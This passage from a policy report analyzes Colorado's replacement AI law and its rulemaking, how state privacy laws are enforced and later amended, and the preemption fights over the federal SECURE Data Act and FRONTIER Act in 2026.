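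But no company is known to have drafted it, and its supporters had been on opposite sides nine months earlier. Its sponsors included Lindstedt and Carter, who had carried HB 1008; Senator Mark Baisley, the Republican whose SB 8 would have repealed the law; and Titone, who had refused to support even a delay. Rodriguez said the bill struck "an appropriate balance of protecting consumers while not being onerous" for companies that make or use AI.

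His case looks stronger if one compares the new law with the 2025 bills instead of the law he passed in 2024. Under HB 1008, the rejected applicant would have learned little more than the name of the tool. Under SB 26-189, she also learns how it affected the decision, and she can correct her data and ask for a review. SB 26-189 lacks the list of 20 characteristics and the joint liability in SB 4, which labor and consumer groups supported. But it gives people a chance at human review, which SB 4 would have dropped along with the appeals process.

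The replacement is hard to call a simple industry victory. By August 2025, consumer groups had supported a bill without the assessments, and Stauss expected them to accept a weaker duty of care and an end to mandatory reports to the attorney general. The final law removed both the duty and the reports. Technology companies had to accept more disclosure than HB 1008 required and a share of liability for discrimination.

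The labor and consumer representatives may not have agreed freely. They endorsed the proposal in March, before xAI sued in April, so the lawsuit can't explain their support. But they may have expected a similar lawsuit, since President Trump had ordered a task force the previous December to challenge state AI laws. They also faced a governor who had wanted the law changed since the day he signed it. The lawsuit probably mattered more to legislators in May, when rejecting the bill would no longer have let the old law take effect on schedule.

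The August delay seems to have mattered more than the lawsuit. Without the delay, SB 24-205 would have taken effect on February 1, 2026, before the work group made its proposal. Companies might have sued sooner, and Polis would have kept pushing for changes, but employers would have had to begin their assessments. Legislators could then have asked what the assessments cost and whether they had found any discrimination. Instead, they repealed the law without that evidence. Critics may have been right that the law was unworkable, but nobody had tried to comply with it under threat of enforcement.

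Colorado is a clearer case of displacement than most in one respect, because the state had already enacted the stronger rules and the lighter law repealed them. It is still unknown whether the stronger rules would have survived in court and how much discrimination they would have prevented.

### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general has to adopt rules on notices, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026. The office asked for comments on a lower and a higher threshold for deciding when a tool is more than a trivial factor in a decision, according to 葉's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A company whose tool falls below the threshold owes people none of the new notices or reviews.

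The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups used the hearing to ask for changes and more time. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Both sides were therefore trying to use the rules to regain some of what they had given up in the compromise statute.

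The U.S. Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that the revised draft had addressed some of its concerns. But Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that a proposed presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision went beyond the statute. He wanted at least 12 months between the rules' final publication and their effective date or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines.

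Weiser's office instead said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise was vague and would not bind the office later. His objection is fair, since a company can't base its plans on an official's stated intentions. The promise also means that an employer who carelessly fails to send a rejected applicant a notice will probably face no penalty during the law's first months in force.

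xAI's case was still pending in early October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The repeal removed most of what the Justice Department had attacked, because the new law contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the exemption for diversity efforts. xAI could still object to the required disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the new law as well, but on November 20 IAPP still expected it to take effect on January 1.

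## After a lighter law passes: enforcement, amendment and federal preemption

Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to know whether legislators will treat it as a base for stronger rules. State privacy laws have a longer record. Virginia's has been in force since January 2023, many states copied it, and several have since strengthened their laws. In 2026, business groups and House Republicans cited these laws as the model for a national privacy law that would override much of what the states had added.

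### What the privacy scorecard measures

In February 2024 the privacy group EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 14 comprehensive privacy laws that states had passed by then. Nearly half failed and none earned an A, according to EPIC's *State Laws are Failing to Protect Privacy* (2024). Virginia's law got an F, as EPIC's deputy director recalled in June 2026 before a House subcommittee (Fitzgerald, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*). The two groups wanted laws to include:

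- limits on how much data companies collect, so that people don't have to manage their own privacy company by company;
- strict rules for every use of sensitive data, such as health, biometric and location data;
- civil-rights safeguards online;
- limits on harmful profiling;
- strong powers to enforce the law and write rules under it.

The grades measure how closely each law matches the one EPIC and PIRG would have written, not whether companies misuse less data in states with better grades. States without a privacy law weren't graded, so the scorecard can't be used to tell whether a failing law is better than none. Virginia's law received a failing grade even though it gave people the right to see, correct and delete their data.

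The scorecard is more useful for comparing the laws with one another. According to the scorecard, every law except California's closely followed a model that industry had first drafted. "Nearly half" of the 14 laws failed, which means at most six, so at least eight passed, and at least seven of those came from the industry model. Kara Williams, who co-wrote the scorecard, called the laws "almost all copy-and-paste versions" of an industry bill. But exact copies would have earned the same grade, so some legislatures had evidently improved the text a good deal by early 2024.

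### Enforcement by attorneys general

Laws on the Virginia model leave enforcement to the attorney general, whose budget limits what the office can do. Connecticut's experience suggests that the wording of the law is a more basic limit. Connecticut's law, like Virginia's, let companies collect whatever was "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclosed. In a report on enforcement in 2024, which Fitzgerald quoted to Congress, the state's attorney general called this an "exploitable standard," because a company can collect more by disclosing more purposes.

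Fitzgerald gave the example of her son's soccer leagues, which each require her to download a new app to see the schedule. The apps have no "disagree" button. If one of them disclosed that it used her data to train AI systems, even an attorney general with ample staff would struggle to show that the collection broke a rule like Connecticut's.

A right to cure also limits enforcement, because officials must give a company time to fix a violation before they can penalize it. Suppose an app earns $500,000 a year by selling people's locations without the consent the law requires, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that the attorney general finds out. If the office could immediately seek $5 million, the expected penalty would be $500,000 a year, about as much as the app earns from the sales. If the office must first offer a cure, the company can stop selling when it receives notice, pay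 nothing and keep what it has already made. The expected penalty is then zero, even if the chance of discovery rises to 90 percent. Hiring more investigators would only shorten the time the company profits from the violation.

Most violations are probably not this calculated. When a small company has misread a definition, a warning letter gets the problem fixed sooner and more cheaply than a lawsuit. According to Fitzgerald, many states have compromised by letting officials decide when to offer a cure or by ending the mandatory cure period one or two years after the law takes effect. An expiry date strengthens a light law automatically, so companies that want to keep the cure period have to persuade the legislature to pass a new bill.

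Cure periods also make it hard to judge an attorney general's enforcement by the number of lawsuits, because a company that fixes its violation in time isn't sued. A low number could mean that companies obey the law, that they fix violations after receiving a letter, or that nobody is looking for violations.

An attorney general can take on large companies when he wants to. Texas, for example, sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, accusing it of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. But this kind of enforcement depends on who holds the office, unlike enforcement through a private right of action. Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, reached several privacy settlements, and in November 2026 Texans elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to succeed him. Bracy writes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that it isn't clear how Johnson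 will follow up on those settlements.

In 2020, California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, a separate regulator that, unlike an attorney general's office, deals only with privacy. California also lets residents delete their data from all data brokers in one step. If 200 brokers held a Virginian's data, that person would have to find and write to each one. In April 2026, the agency sent Congress a letter opposing a national privacy bill that it said would cancel Californians' rights, according to Legis1.

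### Laws that legislators later strengthened

Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have recently amended their privacy laws, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). The amendments add restrictions on precise location data, facial recognition, children's data and guesses about people's sensitive traits, among other things. Delaware will require businesses to investigate the companies they give personal data to, and to document what they find. Twelve states now make companies honor a universal opt-out signal, which Virginia's 2021 law did not require.

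Connecticut offers the best evidence that a light law can lead to a stronger one. By enforcing the 2022 law, the attorney general's office learned where it was weak. Its 2024 report recommended replacing the law's collection rule with Maryland's. Legislators could therefore act on the enforcer's findings instead of choosing between predictions from advocates and lobbyists. They amended the law in 2025 and again in 2026, and Connecticut now bans the sale of some sensitive data. Majority Leader Bob Duff's stronger bills had failed before the light law passed, so the office had no experience enforcing them to report on.

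Oregon and Virginia have also banned some sales of sensitive data, and Oregon's 2025 ban covers precise location data. Their existing privacy laws made this easier, because legislators could add a prohibition to a statute that already defined who was covered and what counted as a sale, which is much less work than writing a privacy law. But Virginians waited about five years for the ban, and the attention that location data has received since 2021 might have led to one even without the earlier law.

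Delegate Sara Love strengthened Delaware's text, an industry-approved template, before Maryland passed it in 2024, so the state did not pass a lighter law first. The law limits data collection in general, lets companies collect sensitive data only if it is "strictly necessary," and bans them from selling sensitive data. According to Fitzgerald, Maryland based its collection rule on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a strong federal bill that a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022 but Congress never passed.

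The lighter bill's failure in Washington may have helped the state pass a stronger health privacy law. The year after the Washington Privacy Act's last defeat, the legislature passed the My Health My Data Act, which Quinlan counts among the country's stronger state protections. If the earlier bill had become law, companies could have told legislators that health data was already protected and that the state should wait to see how that law worked. But the Supreme Court had ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022, which gave legislators an urgent reason to protect health data regardless of what happened to the broader bill.

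Massachusetts has also gone straight to a stronger bill. In June 2026 its House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and let individuals enforce some provisions, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The 2024 scorecard release had listed Massachusetts, Maryland, Maine and Illinois among states considering stronger laws.

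Legislators in most of these states strengthened the rules after passing a light law, though the light law didn't always help them do so. The states that amended their laws are not a random sample, since legislators who return to a subject usually care about it. None of the amendments Quinlan describes gives people a new right to sue. Legislators seem to find it easier to prohibit another practice than to change who can enforce the prohibition. Four more states passed laws. Those in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and Vermont's, which Quinlan calls more expansive, takes effect in 2028.

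### A national bill built on the state model

Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) in April 2026. It came from a working group that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee set up in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*. The group received more than 250 written responses and met with more than 170 organizations, Workforce Bulletin reported.

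The bill would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of profiling used for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. They would have to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general had called an almost identically worded rule exploitable the year before.

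At the June hearing, supporters called the bill a commonsense extension of the nearly two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that Ashli Watts, who runs the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the subcommittee that "the model is proven."

Her organization had some part in creating that record. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, had introduced a stronger privacy bill. Fitzgerald's testimony quoted him saying at a 2024 hearing that the Kentucky Chamber, informed by Amazon, AT&T and other members of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, had been among those demanding that the bill not advance. This is one sponsor's account of his own defeat, but it fits what happened to Duff in Connecticut. If business groups helped keep stronger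 bills from passing, the number of states with the lighter model is better evidence of lobbying than of legislators' preferences.

The number of laws also doesn't show that the model works. To show that, Watts would have needed evidence that companies changed how they handled people's data, or at least that complying was cheap and complaints had fallen.

The bill counts as an industry-backed alternative regardless of who wrote it, because business groups openly supported it and it requires less of companies than several existing laws do. Unlike the state bills, it would also prevent states from imposing stricter requirements.

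### What the bill would take away

The table compares the bill with state laws, using Fitzgerald's counts from June 2026, when 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws.

| Protection | Where it existed | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must honor a browser's opt-out signal | 12 states | Not required; the Commerce Department has three years to report on whether it is feasible |
| Companies must assess whether risky uses of data do more harm than good | 19 states | Not required |
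| People can learn which companies, or kinds of companies, received their data | Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon | No such right |
| Ban on selling some or all sensitive data | Maryland, Oregon, Virginia, Connecticut | Sale allowed with consent |
| Ban on designs that trick people into agreeing | More than a dozen states | None |
| Time to fix violations | Often optional or temporary | Mandatory 45 days, with no end date |

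The entry on browser signals is hard to defend on practical grounds. The Commerce Department would study whether the technology is feasible, but browsers and websites already have it, since about 80 million Americans live in states that require companies to honor the signals.

Fitzgerald said the bill set "a weaker standard than the weakest state law," but that goes too far. The federal bill lets people opt out of profiling and requires consent for sensitive data, while Utah's 2022 law, as passed, did neither. Later in the same testimony, she said only that the bill was weaker than nearly all the state laws, which is easier to defend. She also thought the bill was too strict in requiring a parent's verified consent before a company processed any teenager's data, because she expected parents to get so many requests that they would ignore them.

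Some Republicans had doubts too. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida wanted "a blatant opt-in" before companies could share data. Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked what consent meant online when he scrolled past privacy policies and clicked "yes." His point matters because consent is the bill's main protection for sensitive data, and companies could ask for it in the same document as everything else.

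The bill would override state laws "relating to" its provisions, the broadest wording commonly used for preemption. The Supreme Court has called such clauses "deliberately expansive." Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said the clause would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breaches, civil rights and children's safety. Fitzgerald added that it could block lawsuits. Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok had just agreed to pay $27 million to settle a Kentucky school district's claim that addictive designs harmed students. Many of the district's claims concerned personalized feeds, so she thought companies facing similar suits would argue that the claims against them "related to" the privacy law. Courts might not accept that argument, but school districts would have to spend money answering it.

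### The case for one national law

The best argument for the bill is that it would protect people in the 28 states that had no privacy law in June 2026, since other states' legislatures can't protect them. Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chaired the hearing, said that whether Americans' data is protected "depends entirely on which state they're in."

Suppose a fitness app sells its users' precise locations. Maryland bans the sale, while a state with no privacy law generally lets the app sell the data without asking. Under the SECURE Data Act, the app could sell the data in both states, but only if users consented. The bill would give users in the other state some protection, but on balance it would weaken protection for users in Maryland.

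A federal law can avoid that trade by setting a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, instead of a ceiling. With a floor, the Marylander would keep her ban and the other user would still gain the right to be asked. Fitzgerald listed eight federal privacy laws that work as floors, including those on video rentals and drivers' records, and said no wave of state laws had followed. Those laws cover much narrower subjects, though, so legislators had fewer reasons to add to them. With 23 states now regulating general consumer data, a floor would surely leave companies with differences between state laws to manage.

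EPIC supported the 2022 federal bill and its 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, even though both would have preempted state laws. It judged that their rules were largely stronger than what states had, and both would have let individuals sue for court orders and actual damages. EPIC therefore objects to the 2026 bill mainly because states would give up their laws and get too little in return.

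Officials in some states value the power to legislate for its own sake. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, so the federal bill would have given its residents rights. The state's Office of Consumer Protection still opposed it, arguing that a federal ceiling would keep the legislature from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). The privacy lawyer David Saunders told Quinlan that lawmakers from California and other states with privacy laws had helped defeat the earlier federal bills for similar reasons.

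The SECURE Data Act has almost no chance of passing in its current form. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and shows the bill still in committee at the end of August. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP called the odds of any comprehensive privacy law that year "vanishingly small." Pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Pallone, who called the bill's preemption "sweeping," is in line to chair the committee that would consider the next version.

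A children's safety bill did better with narrower preemption. Pallone and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed on a version that overrode fewer state laws and added a national registry of data brokers. The House passed it in June, but the Senate had not taken it up by September, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

### From a three-year bar to a floor for AI

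Congress's main proposal on AI was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsored the SECURE Data Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI.

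Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would have affected. California would have lost AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content. The list described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," though the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead.

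Some of those standards were stricter than California's SB 53. Both the draft and SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework, but the draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company that broke a rule for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Trahan's office said the draft would also create auditing standards, while SB 53 has no audit requirement.

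The case for national rules is stronger for AI than for privacy. A company can show Marylanders a different consent screen, but it can't realistically train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state would in effect set the rule for everyone. Whether that is a problem depends on how good that state's law is. The federal government also has more people who can evaluate weapons and cyberattack risks than any state government.

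Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor of state law into a federal ceiling. The sunset clause partly addresses his objection, since states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress acted. But three years is a long time in AI, and companies would have lobbied to extend the bar before it expired.

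In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they drew from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Critics later compared it with Anthropic's own proposal. The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size, and the largest developers would have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill's preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor. The table's entries for the last two proposals follow *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

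| | Draft act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate the development of AI models for three years | Put new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones |
| What states could still do | Regulate the use and deployment of AI | Apply general laws, regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and set terms for state purchases | Keep or pass more protective laws |

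California's law on training data might survive the FRONTIER Act, because a summary of training data isn't obviously a disclosure about risk. How much else survived would depend on how broadly courts read "developer," since many companies both build AI systems and use them on people.

A federal floor would require courts to make a difficult comparison between state and federal law. Suppose the federal law requires audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and a state requires reports within 24 hours but no audits. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, the state's shorter deadline would stand and the federal audits would also apply. If it compared them as a whole, it might find the state law less protective and strike it down, including the shorter deadline. Congress could avoid this problem by stating in the bill which comparison to use.

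The executive branch has meanwhile tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. President Trump's December 2025 order created the task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law could override a law like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the federal government's claims there, so the administration got much of what it wanted without having to prove its authority in court.

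As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still pending, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September. The new House will include Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's 2024 AI law. Zweifel-Keegan told Bracy he wouldn't be surprised if Rutinel joined the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two House committees that considered the FRONTIER Act.
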